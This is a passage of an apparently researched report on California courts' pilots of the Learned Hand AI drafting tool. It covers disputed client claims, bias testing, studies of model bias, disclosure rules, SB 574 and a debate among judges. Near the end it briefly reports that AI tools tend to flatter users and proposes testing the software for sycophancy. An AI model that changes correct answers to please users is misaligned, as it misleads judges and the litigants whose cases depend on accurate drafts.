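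The population figure of "over 20 million" allows a rough test of the claim. The Los Angeles court serves over 10 million residents, Michigan has about 10 million, and Riverside County has roughly 2.5 million, so the three named clients reach that figure by themselves. If it covers all of the company's clients, the courts in the other states must serve very few people, or the company left some of them out. If it covers only the courts in ten states, and not the two that the biography names separately, they would serve an average of about two million people per state, which would be a substantial business.

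The biography's wording fits either reading. The number of people a court serves is also a poor measure of how many the software affects, because only a few of the Los Angeles court's judges have access to it.

It's also uncertain what counts as use. The biography describes the software as "currently deployed" with the Los Angeles court, but a spokesperson for that court told CalMatters that even if testing went well, it was "several months, if not years, away from implementing this type of tool". So the company counts a small test as a deployment. By that standard, a trial like Riverside's would also count, and perhaps so would a free trial or one judge with a login, in which case the ten-state claim could be true with only one judge using the software in each state.

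The claim is still worth taking seriously, because the public heard about the agreement Riverside's court signed in February 2026 mainly through a records request. Other courts could have similar agreements that no reporter has asked about. They may also prefer to stay anonymous after seeing the attention Los Angeles received.

In August 2025, the company named Michigan in its announcement and gave no count of other clients. By March 2026, it claimed clients in ten states, which would be quick growth. A startup could manage that in seven months with small trials, but ten court-wide contracts would be much more surprising because courts usually buy slowly.

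Court records reported by CalMatters confirm two clients, Los Angeles and Riverside. For Michigan, the evidence is the company's announcement and some later references to it, including McCormack's comments on the podcast and an editor's note in Daily Journal's *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it*. The note gives 2025 as the year the court began using the software. The contract is very probably real, since a company is unlikely to announce a state supreme court contract that it made up. No public evidence connects a Florida court to the product, although the company has requested state money there.

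The company could settle most of this by publishing a client list that separates contracts, paid trials and individual users. Without one, a court that wants references can call Los Angeles, Riverside and Michigan but has no way to find the rest. Klapper told CalMatters in May 2026 that other courts might follow. As of early December, neither the company nor any court appeared to have named a new client since August.

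| Client | Date | Price | Users | Tasks | Evidence published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan Supreme Court | Contract announced August 2025 | Not public | Court staff, number not public | Legal analysis, drafting and review, in the company's general description | No results; the company describes a comparison with past work |
| Los Angeles County Superior Court | February 2026 to early 2027 | About $314,000 | Six civil judges and their research attorneys | Research, summaries of motions, help with tentative rulings | No results; CalMatters reported contract terms |
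| Riverside County Superior Court | February 2026 | $10,000 | Seven civil and probate attorneys | Mainly research memos, no tentative rulings | No results; CalMatters reported the agreement and emails |
| Unnamed courts in the "ten states" | Claimed by March 2026 | Not public | Not public | Not public | None |

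## The dispute over criminal cases and racial bias claims

The two California courts have so far used the software for civil and probate work. But according to the CalMatters article that the Pulitzer Center republished, the Los Angeles contract also allows it for two kinds of criminal motions, those to suppress evidence and those for relief after a conviction. Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles County district attorney, called this the "greatest concern" about the contract.

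Nobody had reported any such use by the middle of 2026. In March, KFI AM 640 relayed that the court wasn't using the software in any criminal proceeding, and there was no sign by early December that this had changed. The later news about AI in California's criminal courts concerns prosecutors. Johnson (2026) reported in *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* that a state appeals court would appoint a judge to investigate AI errors in four cases. Nothing connects Learned Hand with those errors. They may be an argument for part of its product, because software that checks lawyers' citations could be useful in criminal cases without drafting rulings.

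### What a mistake would cost

Suppose police stop a car for a broken taillight, search the trunk and find a gun. The driver's lawyer files a motion to suppress, arguing that the search was illegal. If the judge agrees, prosecutors can't use the gun to prove their case, and a charge of illegal possession will probably fail. If the judge wrongly denies the motion, the driver will probably plead guilty. Hochman worries that an error could send an innocent person to prison or let a guilty one go free.

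Suppression motions often depend on testimony. An officer may say that a driver agreed to a search, and the driver may deny it. The judge has to hear them both and decide whom to believe, so the software would be drafting from the papers before the judge had heard the most important evidence. That makes suppression a worse fit for the software than summary judgment, where the judge isn't supposed to decide who is more believable. The software could still help with the law, such as by finding cases about when police can search a trunk without a warrant.

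Both sides usually have a lawyer at a suppression hearing, so someone can object to a bad tentative ruling. After a conviction, a prisoner often writes the petition alone, and the court can deny it without a hearing. Prosecutors will contest a draft that wrongly favors the prisoner, but there may be nobody to point out a mistake that favors the prosecution. In California, the prisoner generally can't appeal the denial and has to file a new petition in a higher court. Mistakes against prisoners would therefore be harder to discover than mistakes in their favor, and few complaints wouldn't show that the software was accurate.

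### How the Racial Justice Act works

The most disputed possible use is for claims under California's Racial Justice Act of 2020. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the US Supreme Court required defendants to prove intentional discrimination in their own case, so evidence of bias across the system wasn't enough. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) describes the California law as rejecting that rule. The law doesn't require defendants to prove that anyone meant to discriminate.

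The act covers pending cases, and lawmakers extended it to older ones in stages. Since January 1, 2026, people with felony convictions have been able to bring a claim no matter how old the judgment is, according to the text in the California Legislature's *AB 1071* (2025). Prisoners file a habeas petition, while people who are no longer in custody file a motion to vacate the conviction or sentence. They can allege four kinds of violation, all of which also cover ethnicity and national origin:

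- A judge, lawyer, police officer, expert witness or juror in the case was biased against the defendant because of race.
- One of those people used racially discriminatory language or otherwise showed bias during the trial, whether or not they meant to.
- The defendant faced a more serious charge or conviction than similar people of other races, as part of a pattern in the county.
- The defendant received a longer sentence than similar people, as part of a county pattern linked to the race of defendants or victims.

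A prisoner's petition then goes through several stages, each with its own test.

| Stage | What the court decides | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Whether to appoint one for a prisoner who can't afford it | A plausible allegation, or a request from the State Public Defender |
| Records | Whether the state must hand over evidence | Good cause |
| First review | Whether the claim deserves a hearing | Facts that, if true, show a "substantial likelihood" of a violation |
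| Hearing | Whether a violation occurred | More likely than not |
| Remedy | What to do about a violation | Usually a new proceeding or a new sentence, which can't be longer than the old one |

A "substantial likelihood" is more than a mere possibility but can be less than 50%. Lawmakers deliberately made the early tests easy to meet, because a prisoner may need a lawyer and the state's records to find the evidence. They found that courts had applied stricter tests than lawmakers intended and refused to appoint lawyers far more often than they appointed them. The amendments that took effect in 2026 were meant to correct this.

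Drafting software could easily repeat the old mistake by citing an earlier ruling that demanded too much from a prisoner. The ruling is real and a draft could describe it accurately, so the citation would pass a check of its page and holding. The software would also need to account for the change in the law.

The amended law requires a judge who denies a claim at the first review to explain the factual and legal reasons, which should make it harder to reject a petition without thinking about it. But a language model can write plausible reasons in seconds, so the requirement would offer less protection if the judge only edited a model's draft.

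### The evidence judges have to weigh

Courts can consider evidence such as statistics, expert opinions and sworn testimony. Suppose 80 of 200 Black defendants convicted of robbery in a county received extra prison time for using a gun, compared with 40 of 200 white defendants. The rates are 40% and 20%, and dividing the first by the second gives a relative risk of 2. Komarla also describes the odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of receiving the extra time. In this example, it is (80 × 160) ÷ (120 × 40), or about 2.7. Both figures suggest a large disparity.

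Now suppose that 150 of the Black defendants had earlier convictions, but only 50 of the white defendants did. In each group, half of the people with earlier convictions got the extra time, as did 10% of those without. The disparity disappears once the court compares people with similar records. But the act also requires judges to consider any evidence that biased policing affected those records. The same figures could therefore support either side, so a draft that gave only one of the comparisons would be misleading even if its arithmetic was right.

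Few decisions exist to guide the software or the judge. Komarla cites a state committee that found only three cases in which a trial court had decided a statistical claim on its merits after a hearing. Courts denied two of the claims, partly because they rejected the experts' methods.

Komarla, who founded a nonprofit that builds software for these claims, tested how well GPT-5-mini explained such statistics. Ordinary code did the calculations, and the model wrote 30 reports from the results. On average, people trained in statistics rated the reports about 0.80 out of 1 for explaining the margin of uncertainty, but only 0.61 for explaining the limits of the sample. Explaining those limits poorly is a serious weakness, since a small county may have only a handful of comparable cases. GPT-5-mini is a small model, and stronger ones may do better.

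Slurs and coded language can also be evidence under the act, and lawmakers listed "thug" and "superpredator" among words that courts had wrongly excused. Evidence that prosecutors use a word mainly about defendants of one race is relevant too. Searching thousands of transcripts for such a pattern is close to the method Klapper defended in law school. Software would be good at it, but someone would still have to decide what the word meant in a particular trial.

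Busy courts have reason to want help. California's chief justice, Patricia Guerrero, said in 2025 that the Racial Justice Act made criminal caseloads harder to manage, according to Daily Journal's *Expansion of Racial Justice Act stalls over cost concerns* (2025). The state Supreme Court has also been sending claims back to trial courts. Ettinger (2025) reported that in one case the justices told a court to consider why a prisoner with statistics about Three Strikes sentences in Orange County shouldn't get a lawyer.

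Some of the extra work comes from the petition forms. *Criminal Procedure*, a Judicial Council of California proposal to revise them, notes that prisoners without a racial bias claim were ticking boxes meant for such claims. But a prisoner who ticks the box and writes two confused sentences may have a plausible claim, and whether the prisoner gets a lawyer depends on the court's decision about that. Sorting these petitions may therefore be less suited to software than it seems.

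### The luncheon in March

Some Los Angeles judges first heard about the Learned Hand contract in March 2026, during an annual tour of the county's courthouses by Judges Yvette Verastegui and Olivia Rosales. The two lead the court's criminal branch and use the tour to discuss operations and workload. At a luncheon, they said the tool could help with Racial Justice Act petitions in the future.

One judge who was there told CalMatters that Verastegui and Rosales said the software could write tentative decisions for judges to consider when denying petitions or moving them to the next stage.

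The judge called the idea "outrageous" and "an extremely perilous road", and said it would mean treating prisoners as interchangeable instead of as people with their own experiences. A second judge who remembered the presentation said they wouldn't trust the tool even to summarize one of these petitions. Both spoke anonymously because of judicial conduct rules. Both said the presenters raised the possibility, but only the first judge described the tentative decisions.

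Klapper and Slayton then denied that the court had any plans for this use. A spokesperson later confirmed that the contract permits it, "but that possibility has not commenced in any way".

Even if the court had made no decision, two judges who run its criminal branch had described the use to their colleagues, so it was more than a critic's speculation. Klapper, who had also suggested it to Riverside's court, told CalMatters that the company would first need to develop any such feature with the court and evaluate it for bias.

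### A prosecutor and a public defender object

Hochman accepts that AI will come to the courts but would rather limit it to routine, repetitive tasks. Hochman worries that drafts could sway judges and objects to trusting AI's analysis without knowing what information it relies on. Links to sources partly address this objection, but they don't show why the software recommended denying a motion or which pages it ignored.

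Elizabeth Lashley-Haynes, a deputy public defender in Los Angeles who specializes in these claims, said that using the tool to review them would be "highly problematic and bordering on unethical". She believes AI is far from able to understand words with racial undertones. That probably goes too far, because language models are trained on a great deal of writing about race and can often explain why a phrase is offensive. But recognizing a familiar insult is easier than deciding whether a prosecutor's remark about a defendant's nickname appealed to racial bias in a particular trial. There is no public evidence that Learned Hand's software can do this reliably.

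Hochman and Lashley-Haynes would normally be on opposite sides of a petition, but here they agree, for different reasons. Hochman's argument applies to any criminal motion, while Lashley-Haynes's is about racial bias claims. A court that excluded those claims but used the software for suppression motions would meet her objection without addressing Hochman's concern.

### Can a court test the software for bias?

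Klapper doesn't claim that the software is free of bias. "I'm saying we can test it and people have tested it," Klapper told CalMatters, calling this an advantage over humans. Klapper is partly right that the software can be tested, but the claim that people have tested it is hard to assess because the company hasn't published results.

A court could take 500 old suppression motions and make two copies of each file. The two would differ only in whether they imply the defendant is Black or white, perhaps through the name and the police description. The software would then recommend a ruling for every copy.

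Suppose the two recommendations match in 440 of 500 pairs. In 40 pairs the software recommends denial only for the Black defendant, and in 20 only for the white defendant. The denial rate is four percentage points higher for Black defendants. If race made no difference, the 60 mismatches would split about evenly, and chance would produce a split this uneven less than 2% of the time. The court should also run some identical copies for comparison.

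Nobody could test a single human judge this way, because the judge would recognize the second copy. Researchers can give different versions to different judges, but that measures bias in a group. The statistics used under the Racial Justice Act also test human decisions, though after the fact and with much messier data. Klapper is right that software is easier to test, but human bias can also be tested.

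Passing the test wouldn't prove that the software was fair, because other information in a file can act as a substitute for race. COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will commit new crimes, doesn't use race as an input, so changing only the race in a file wouldn't change its score. Yet an analysis that CalMatters cites found it more likely to label Black people as future offenders than white people with similar records.

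*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) used mock cases in which the only evidence was a defendant's statement, written either in African American Language or in the English that white Americans commonly speak. A test that changed names but not the statement would miss bias against the dialect. The study compared the models' answers and also looked for bias inside the models. Learned Hand buys its models from other companies, so it would probably need their help to examine them this way.

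The test would also miss errors that affect everyone equally. If the software recommended denying nine out of ten valid petitions whatever the prisoner's race, it would pass. And if a police report left out facts that helped the driver, both copies would omit them.

Klapper's argument is weakest for Racial Justice Act petitions, the claims that alarmed the judges at the luncheon, because they are the hardest to test this way. Suppose a prosecutor compared a Black defendant to an animal. If the defendant is white in the copy, the remark may lose its racial meaning, and a different recommendation could be correct. County statistics about Black defendants wouldn't support the white defendant's claim either. Legal experts could write matched petitions about different racial groups, each with its own remarks and statistics, but they would have to judge whether each pair was equally strong.

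### What studies of model bias have found

In the largest relevant experiment, *LLMs on Trial* (2025), Hu, Xue and colleagues took 1,100 Chinese criminal court documents and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or the level of the court, to produce 177,100 versions. They left out crimes for which a detail was legally relevant, then asked models to sentence the defendant. On average, changing a detail that shouldn't matter changed the answer in more than 15% of documents.

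To separate bias from random variation, the researchers looked for case details that consistently raised or lowered sentences. They tested 96 changes to these details, about five of which should look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Fourteen of the 15 models had significantly more than that. When the defendant's sex mattered, the models generally treated women more leniently, as earlier research found human courts do.

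These results don't measure racial bias in Learned Hand's product. The 14 models were biased across a mix of personal and procedural details. Most were small or medium-sized, and none had a legal database to search. The prison terms the models predicted differed from the real ones by more than five years on average. But the models that predicted real sentences more accurately also tended to be more biased. This should concern courts that test software against old rulings, because software that closely matches past judges' decisions may also reproduce their prejudices.

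*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Cho-Ying Wu, 2026) used American criminal law and newer models. Wu had 20 models play jurors with different political views and collected 432,000 decisions about defendants from various backgrounds. An emotional statement could make the verdict harsher, because the simulated jurors sometimes took it as a sign of guilt. The jurors' assigned political views also strongly affected severity. Playing a juror is different from drafting a ruling, but a prisoner writing without a lawyer may well make an emotional appeal, so a court should test whether such appeals affect the drafts, as well as whether race does.

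Studies that isolate the effect of race outside the courtroom have had mixed results. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested 11 models on matched emergency calls, where one version described the suspect as a Black man and the other didn't mention race. Three of the five scenarios showed no overall effect. Mentioning race made the English-language response slightly more urgent for a drunk, aggressive man outside a bar, but had the opposite effect in another scenario. A court that looked only at an average across all its motions could miss biases that cancel out.

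In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) found much larger effects in two small models. One admitted 26% more white than Black applicants to a university when names signaled race, and the other hired 60% more Asian than white applicants. Rewording the instructions in several ways did not make the decisions fair. Learned Hand's suppliers sell far more capable models, so these percentages are weak evidence about its product, but a court shouldn't assume that telling a model to ignore race will work.

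Removing race from the file is a more promising approach for ordinary motions. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), adding race and gender details to a scenario moved GPT-4.1's answer by an average of 3.85 logits, a measure of how strongly a model favors one answer. A shift that large would raise a 50% chance of saying yes to about 98%, or lower it to about 2%. Hiding those details could therefore matter a lot, although the figure combines race with gender and wasn't shown to come from legal decisions. For a suppression motion, court staff could often remove them before uploading the file. They couldn't do this for a Racial Justice Act petition, because the claim can't be assessed without the defendant's race.

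## What litigants are told

California regulates how its courts use generative AI but seldom requires them to tell the parties about it. If a court denied a prisoner's petition with the software's help, the prisoner might never find out, and the shopper in the supermarket case might not either.

The two main texts are Rule of Court 10.430 and Standard of Judicial Administration 10.80. The Judicial Council of California, which makes rules for the state's courts, adopted both in July 2025, and they took effect that September. Its *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) contains the official wording.

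### A rule for courts and a standard for judges

Rule 10.430 required any court that didn't ban generative AI to adopt a policy on it by December 15, 2025. The policy must cover all AI use by court staff, but it has to cover judges only when they use AI for tasks outside their "adjudicative role", such as writing a speech or a budget memo.

Standard 10.80 covers judges when they decide cases. It is worded as advice, telling them what they "should" do.

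| | Rule 10.430 | Standard 10.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Staff for any purpose; judicial officers when they aren't deciding cases | Judicial officers when they are deciding cases |
| Force | Courts must put these terms in their policies | Judicial officers "should" follow it |
| Disclosure | Required if the final version of a work for the public consists entirely of AI output | Consider whether to disclose AI use in content for the public |
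| Confidentiality | No nonpublic information in a public AI system | The same, as advice |
| Checking | Reasonable steps to verify accuracy, fix errors and remove biased content | The same, as advice, including for material that others prepare for the judge |

Neither text defines "adjudicative role". A judge ruling on the supermarket's motion is clearly acting in that role, so the standard governs the judge's work. The research attorney who prepares the memo is court staff and comes under the rule, so both texts can apply to a single ruling.

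The confidentiality terms are stricter than they look, because they count an AI system as public if anyone other than judicial officers and court staff can see what the court uploads or use it to train AI. "Court staff" includes contractors, which probably covers Learned Hand's engineers. It's less clear whether the term covers employees of the companies whose language models process the text. A court would want a contract that stops those companies from looking at the files or training on them. CalMatters obtained the Los Angeles contract but didn't report whether it includes those restrictions. They would matter even if the court used only old motions, because an old file can contain someone's medical records.

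The checking duty also has a gap, because users must review AI material for accuracy but not for completeness. An early version of the rule required both, but the state's AI task force, which drafted the two versions, dropped the word "complete" so that it would be possible to tell whether someone had complied. A draft could therefore be accurate in every sentence and still omit *Ortega*, the precedent that might have saved the shopper's case.

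Judges should also check AI material that others prepare for them, but neither text requires research attorneys to tell the judge which parts of a memo came from software. A local policy could require this, which would be an easy improvement.

### How the disclosure duty shrank

The task force first proposed a wider duty, requiring courts to disclose AI use whenever AI output made up a "substantial portion" of a work for the public. In a June 2025 report, it explained why it changed the proposal. A state technology committee later included that report in the packet titled *Minutes of Open Meeting* (Judicial Council of California, 2025).

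Twelve of the 19 comments on the proposal included requests to change the disclosure terms. Several people wanted courts to disclose any use of AI, even if it had produced only an early draft. Others wanted disclosure to be optional. Many asked what "substantial" meant, since one important paragraph could be a small part of a long document.

The task force replaced "a substantial portion" with "entirely" instead of defining the term, which it called premature while courts were still working out how to use AI. It worried that a label would make readers distrust good work, or assume that no human had been involved even if the label said otherwise. It also worried that staff would avoid useful tools rather than disclose them.

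Six of the comments asked for a ban on using AI to write opinions and orders or do similar work. The task force replied that a ban on anything affecting the substance of a decision would rule out trusted legal research tools and even some grammar checkers. This is a good objection to a very broad ban but a weaker reason for narrowing disclosure to "entirely", because a court can easily tell a grammar check from a first draft of a ruling.

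### The policies in Los Angeles and Riverside

Most of California's 58 superior courts have chosen to allow generative AI, according to *Where Calif. State Courts Landed On Generative AI Use Rules* (Sawicki, 2026). Some publish their policies. The Santa Barbara Superior Court's *Generative AI Policy* (2025), adopted on the day of the deadline, copies key definitions from the state rule.

The Los Angeles and Riverside policies don't appear to be online, so the best account is CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk, and You Won’t Know* (2026). Both policies require disclosure only if AI wrote the whole of a "motion, decision, or other document". The state rule lets courts require more disclosure, but neither court seems to have done so.

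The word "decision" is a little surprising, because a policy under Rule 10.430 doesn't have to cover judges' work on cases. The two courts may have gone slightly further than the state requires, or CalMatters may have summarized the policies loosely. The difference matters only if a judge adopts a draft unchanged.

Both courts refused to tell CalMatters whether plaintiffs knew about the tests. If Los Angeles has tested the tool only on motions already decided, as its spokesperson said, the parties had no pending ruling to contest. Riverside isn't known to have given a similar assurance.

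### Three rulings on the supermarket's motion

If the judge grants the supermarket's motion and the shopper loses, what the shopper learns depends on how the judge and the research attorney used the software.

**The software drafts a memo, and the judge writes the ruling.** The rule's disclosure duty doesn't cover the memo, which is internal, or the ruling, which isn't entirely AI output because the judge wrote it. The standard at most calls for the judge to consider disclosure, and even that is debatable, since the software helped with the research but wrote none of the text the public sees. The shopper probably won't be told about the software, even though the memo may have recommended the outcome and left out the gap in the sweep log.

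**The software drafts the ruling, and the judge edits it.** The judge should consider telling the parties but doesn't have to. The rule sets no minimum amount of editing. The task force described its target as content that no person has "created or edited", so changing one sentence in a ten-page draft might be enough to avoid the duty to disclose. The Los Angeles court instructs its judges to edit every draft. If a judge does so, the court will never have to disclose that the software drafted that judge's rulings.

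**The judge adopts the software's draft unchanged.** The ruling now consists entirely of AI output, but it's still unclear whether anyone must disclose that. If the research attorney generated the draft, the rule for staff seems to apply, which would make disclosure mandatory. If the judge generated it while deciding the motion, the standard applies, and the judge need only consider disclosure. The shopper would receive the same document either way. The local policies would require disclosure in both cases, if CalMatters described them precisely.

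The task force acknowledged that courts might struggle to tell whether they had to disclose AI use when a staff attorney had written part of a ruling. It made the mandatory duty to disclose so narrow that this conflict would rarely arise.

Judges also have an incentive not to disclose heavy use of AI. The task force concluded that California's judicial ethics code probably bars judges from having AI decide issues or write their opinions for them. A judge who announced that software wrote an entire ruling would be inviting a complaint, and would attract much less attention by changing a few words and saying nothing.

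### Should courts tell the parties?

The main argument for disclosure is that people can't contest what they don't know about. Under the tentative ruling procedure, the shopper's lawyer may have only an hour to decide whether to ask for a hearing. A lawyer who knew that the ruling began as a software draft might use that hour to look for missing precedents and read the cited pages.

A careful lawyer would check a losing ruling anyway, but some lawyers are careless and some parties have no lawyer. With disclosure, a lawyer would also know where to look, because language models have known weaknesses, such as failing to notice wrong page references. A lawyer who knows nothing about the research attorney can't predict that person's mistakes in the same way.

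The usual reply is that courts don't disclose drafts by human clerks either. A party doesn't learn which research attorney wrote the memo, whether the judge rewrote it, or how closely the judge read it. The argument is that the source of the words shouldn't matter if the judge is responsible for all of them.

This works fairly well when software finds cases and a judge then reads them. It works less well when a judge lightly edits a draft written by software, because the parties can reasonably assume that a trained lawyer who answers to the court read the file before anyone wrote a ruling, and that may not have happened. The public also knows that judges have clerks, but many people would be surprised to learn that a language model wrote a judge's first draft.

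The other objections are practical. One superior court told the task force that disclosure could be a burden and do little for public trust. If courts had to disclose every use of AI, including AI features in ordinary legal research, most rulings might eventually carry the same label, and lawyers would stop reading it.

A court could avoid most of these problems by posting a notice next to its tentative rulings. The notice would list the judges who use the software, the types of motion they use it for, and whether it drafts memos, rulings or both. This would cost very little. The shopper wouldn't learn from the notice how the judge handled a particular motion, so the court could also add a line to any ruling that began as a software draft. The retired judge John Kralik is among those calling for disclosure.

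### The bill that would have required it

For a short time in 2026, California lawmakers considered a much stronger duty. Senator Tom Umberg's bill, SB 574, was mainly about lawyers who file briefs with invented citations. The June 22 version would also have required judges in civil and criminal cases to disclose whether they, or anyone who helped research or draft a ruling, had relied on generative AI. The requirement would have applied to all three versions of the supermarket ruling.

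Lawmakers knew about Learned Hand by then. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026), an analysis for a July 1 hearing, mentions the Los Angeles pilot. It also reports that an agreed amendment would replace the disclosure duty with an order to the Judicial Council to revisit Standard 10.80 every two years, but it gives no reason for the change.

Daily Journal's *AI ethics bill for courts moves ahead in Assembly committee* (2026), published the same day, was slightly out of date in describing the bill as requiring judges to disclose AI use. It added that the Judicial Council had adopted "similar rules" in 2025, which is misleading, because the council, in its standard, asks judges only to consider disclosure. The article quotes Umberg as wanting to be "transparent as to how AI is implemented in the courts".

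The governor signed the bill on September 30, 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), requires the council to "publicly revisit, and revise as necessary" the standard. It drops the two-year schedule and sets no deadline. No proposed revision had appeared by early December.

The new law sets much stricter rules for other people in the legal system. Lawyers must tell the court if they used generative AI for any document they submit. Arbitrators, whom parties often pay to decide disputes privately, can't delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI. Before relying on AI-generated information from outside the record, they must make appropriate disclosures to the parties and, where practical, let them comment.

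The law should take effect on January 1, 2027. After that, the supermarket's lawyer will have to tell the judge if they use AI to write the motion, but the judge still won't have to tell the lawyer about using AI to write the ruling. Some difference is defensible, because lawyers argue for one side and far more invented citations have come from lawyers than from judges. It's harder to explain why someone whose case goes to a private arbitrator should have a firmer right to this information than someone in a public court.

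### What a party can do about a bad ruling

Of the main remedies, only an appeal can change the result. A California appeals court looks at the summary judgment papers afresh, so the shopper could win by pointing to *Ortega* and the missing log entry, regardless of who or what had drafted the ruling. The shopper would still have to pay for the appeal and wait for a decision.

Knowing about the software matters more to a litigant when the law gives the judge discretion, as on a motion for attorney fees. Appeals courts usually defer to the judge's choice because the judge was supposed to weigh the circumstances personally. If the judge signed the software's draft without doing that, there was no choice to defer to, and failure to exercise discretion can be a ground for reversal. But a party needs evidence to argue this. The court rule that opens many administrative records to the public doesn't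 cover records of a judge's deliberations, so a request might turn up the software contract but not the draft.

A party can also complain to California's Commission on Judicial Performance, which investigates judges and can discipline them but can't reverse their rulings. The complaint could cite the ethics code, which requires judges to decide cases personally. The commission would probably need some sign that the judge had left the decision to software. The clearest sign would be an obvious error, such as an invented case, so a judge who relied too heavily on a polished draft would be much harder to catch.

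Suing the judge is very unlikely to work. T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself in a Nevada family court case, sued Judge Mari Parlade in federal court over a ruling on his motions. According to *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made* (Berman, 2026), Phillips alleged that Parlade had relied wholly on AI, "without any discretionary human thought". He argued that a ruling made that way wasn't a judicial act, so the immunity that normally protects judges from lawsuits shouldn't apply.

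US District Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the case on August 12, 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* describes the test. A court asks whether judges ordinarily do this kind of thing, whether the judge was acting officially and in chambers, and whether the dispute grew out of a case that judge was handling. Issuing a ruling in a pending case easily meets this test. Navarro also rejected Phillips's argument that handing the whole decision to AI put the ruling outside Parlade's jurisdiction.

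Judicial immunity depends on the kind of act, not on how carefully the judge performed it, so Phillips would have lost even if his allegation were true. Navarro didn't decide whether Parlade had used AI or whether the law allows judges to use it this way, so the decision isn't an endorsement of AI-written rulings. It doesn't bind California's courts, but other courts would probably reach the same result because judicial immunity is old and very broad.

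## The argument among judges over AI drafts

A losing party can seldom learn how a judge produced a ruling and can't sue over it, so judges mostly decide for themselves how far to rely on AI drafts. Several current and former judges argued about this in 2026 in the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper. They disagreed mainly over whether a draft by software differs in any important way from one by a law clerk.

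### The exchange in the Daily Journal

Arthur Gilbert, a retired justice of the California Court of Appeal, began the argument on April 6 with his column *'The horror! The horror!'* (2026). He was dismayed to read that the Los Angeles trial court where he was once a judge was trying out Learned Hand, and he feared that AI would take away judges' ability to think for themselves. ChatGPT wrote two of the column's paragraphs at his request. Both attack AI in polished prose, and one calls it a "digital oracle". Gilbert tells readers afterward that ChatGPT wrote them, and admits that they're "not bad".

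Judge Riff, the head of the Los Angeles civil division, replied that the column was "more than a little catastrophizing". But Riff also quoted the "digital oracle" line as Gilbert's own opinion and called it wrong, when ChatGPT had written it. The mistake is small, but awkward for a court whose main safeguard is that judges will read machine-written text carefully.

Bridget McCormack, the former chief justice of Michigan, answered Gilbert in the Daily Journal on April 13. She argued that each of his objections also applies to the clerks and staff attorneys who have drafted for American judges for over a century. She was more worried about delay, and described a single mother whose summary judgment motion had sat in a pile for 14 months. She also cited a Gallup poll in which only 35% of Americans said they had confidence in the courts.

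Amy Cyphert, a law professor at West Virginia University, said in Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) that AI could add a lot of value in federal courts but could also weaken public confidence, which is already very low. Michael Kelley, a trial judge in Paso Robles, sided with Gilbert, arguing in *Does the future of judging look like Billings Learned Hand* (2026) that AI can't replace the human reasoning and legitimacy of a written decision.

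Gilbert replied to his critics in *The horror of misunderstanding* (2026). McCormack had found it odd that he tested the technology, saw that it worked and then panicked. Gilbert answered that he was afraid because it worked so well, and that people would come to depend on it. By July, in *I lied* (2026), he accepted that courts might use carefully checked AI in "pedestrian" cases where AI may have written the briefs too. That put him fairly close to McCormack on routine motions.

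John Kralik, the retired Los Angeles judge, made the most detailed attack on the comparison with clerks on August 28. He and McCormack both have ties to private arbitration, so neither is a complete outsider, though their arguments may still be right. The arbitration association McCormack led builds AI tools, while Kralik is affiliated with ADR Services, whose policy is that its arbitrators won't delegate findings, legal conclusions or the drafting of awards to AI.

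### How well the comparison with clerks holds up

McCormack is right that many judges don't write their own first drafts. *Written Opinions in State Intermediate Appellate Courts*, a law journal article about courts like Gilbert's, states in a section heading that "law clerks write most" of those courts' opinions. Clerks also make mistakes. Lebovits, a New York judge, notes in the guide *AI and the Courts* (2026) that a judge has the same duty to check a draft whether a person or a machine wrote it.

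Kralik demands more of judges, arguing in *The thinking judge cannot be automated* (2026) that they must personally read the key pleadings and evidence and write the essential parts of their decisions. His position is consistent, but a judge who followed it would also have to give up many clerk-written drafts.

Kralik's better argument is that a judge can teach a research attorney how that judge approaches a case. He says his last research attorney worked as an extension of his own approach, "not that of every other judge". Learned Hand's software can use samples of a judge's writing, but a similar style doesn't guarantee similar judgment. The samples might show that a judge likes short paragraphs without showing why the judge distrusts witnesses who change their story late in a case.

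But many judges have nobody like Kralik's research attorney. Karin Schwartz, a judge in Alameda County, handles about 890 civil cases worth more than $35,000 and 40 smaller ones. Schwartz (2026) writes in *Beyond chatbots* that she gets one-third of a research attorney's time, with the rest going to two other assignments. If that attorney works 1,800 hours a year, her share comes to about 39 minutes per case. Without software, a judge in that position often has no draft to work from.

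Gilbert replied to McCormack that he talked to his clerks. They argued, yelled and laughed while working out the law. A user can ask Learned Hand's software follow-up questions, but a good clerk will also tell a judge, without being asked, that the judge is wrong. Lebovits warns that AI tools can reinforce a user's biases because they tend to produce answers that please the user. Some clerks also flatter their judges. A court could test the software for flattery by having judges wrongly object to a correct draft and counting how often the software changes its answer.

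Kralik also asks how a litigant could find the programmers to hold them to account. This is a weaker point, because litigants don't usually learn who the research attorney was either.

His stronger complaint is about access. Lawyers can buy Westlaw and Lexis and use them to check a judge's work, but Learned Hand sells only to courts. A lawyer can look up every case a ruling cites, but can't run the same papers through the software to see what it tends to miss. But if the company sold it to lawyers, they could rewrite a brief until the software recommended a ruling in their favor.

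Kralik wants California to hire people instead, and thinks it needs at least 100 more judges and justices. The state pays its trial judges more than $200,000 a year, so the $314,000 at stake in the pilot would cover one judge's salary and perhaps part of the staff. A hundred judges would cost over $20 million a year in salaries alone. Canceling the contract wouldn't get the state much closer to that, although lawmakers might use cheap software as an excuse not to pay for judges. Schwartz wants more judges and staff regardless of what happens with AI.

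### One reading of the law

The comparison with clerks is weakest when many judges use the same program, because one misreading of a precedent could spread across a whole court.

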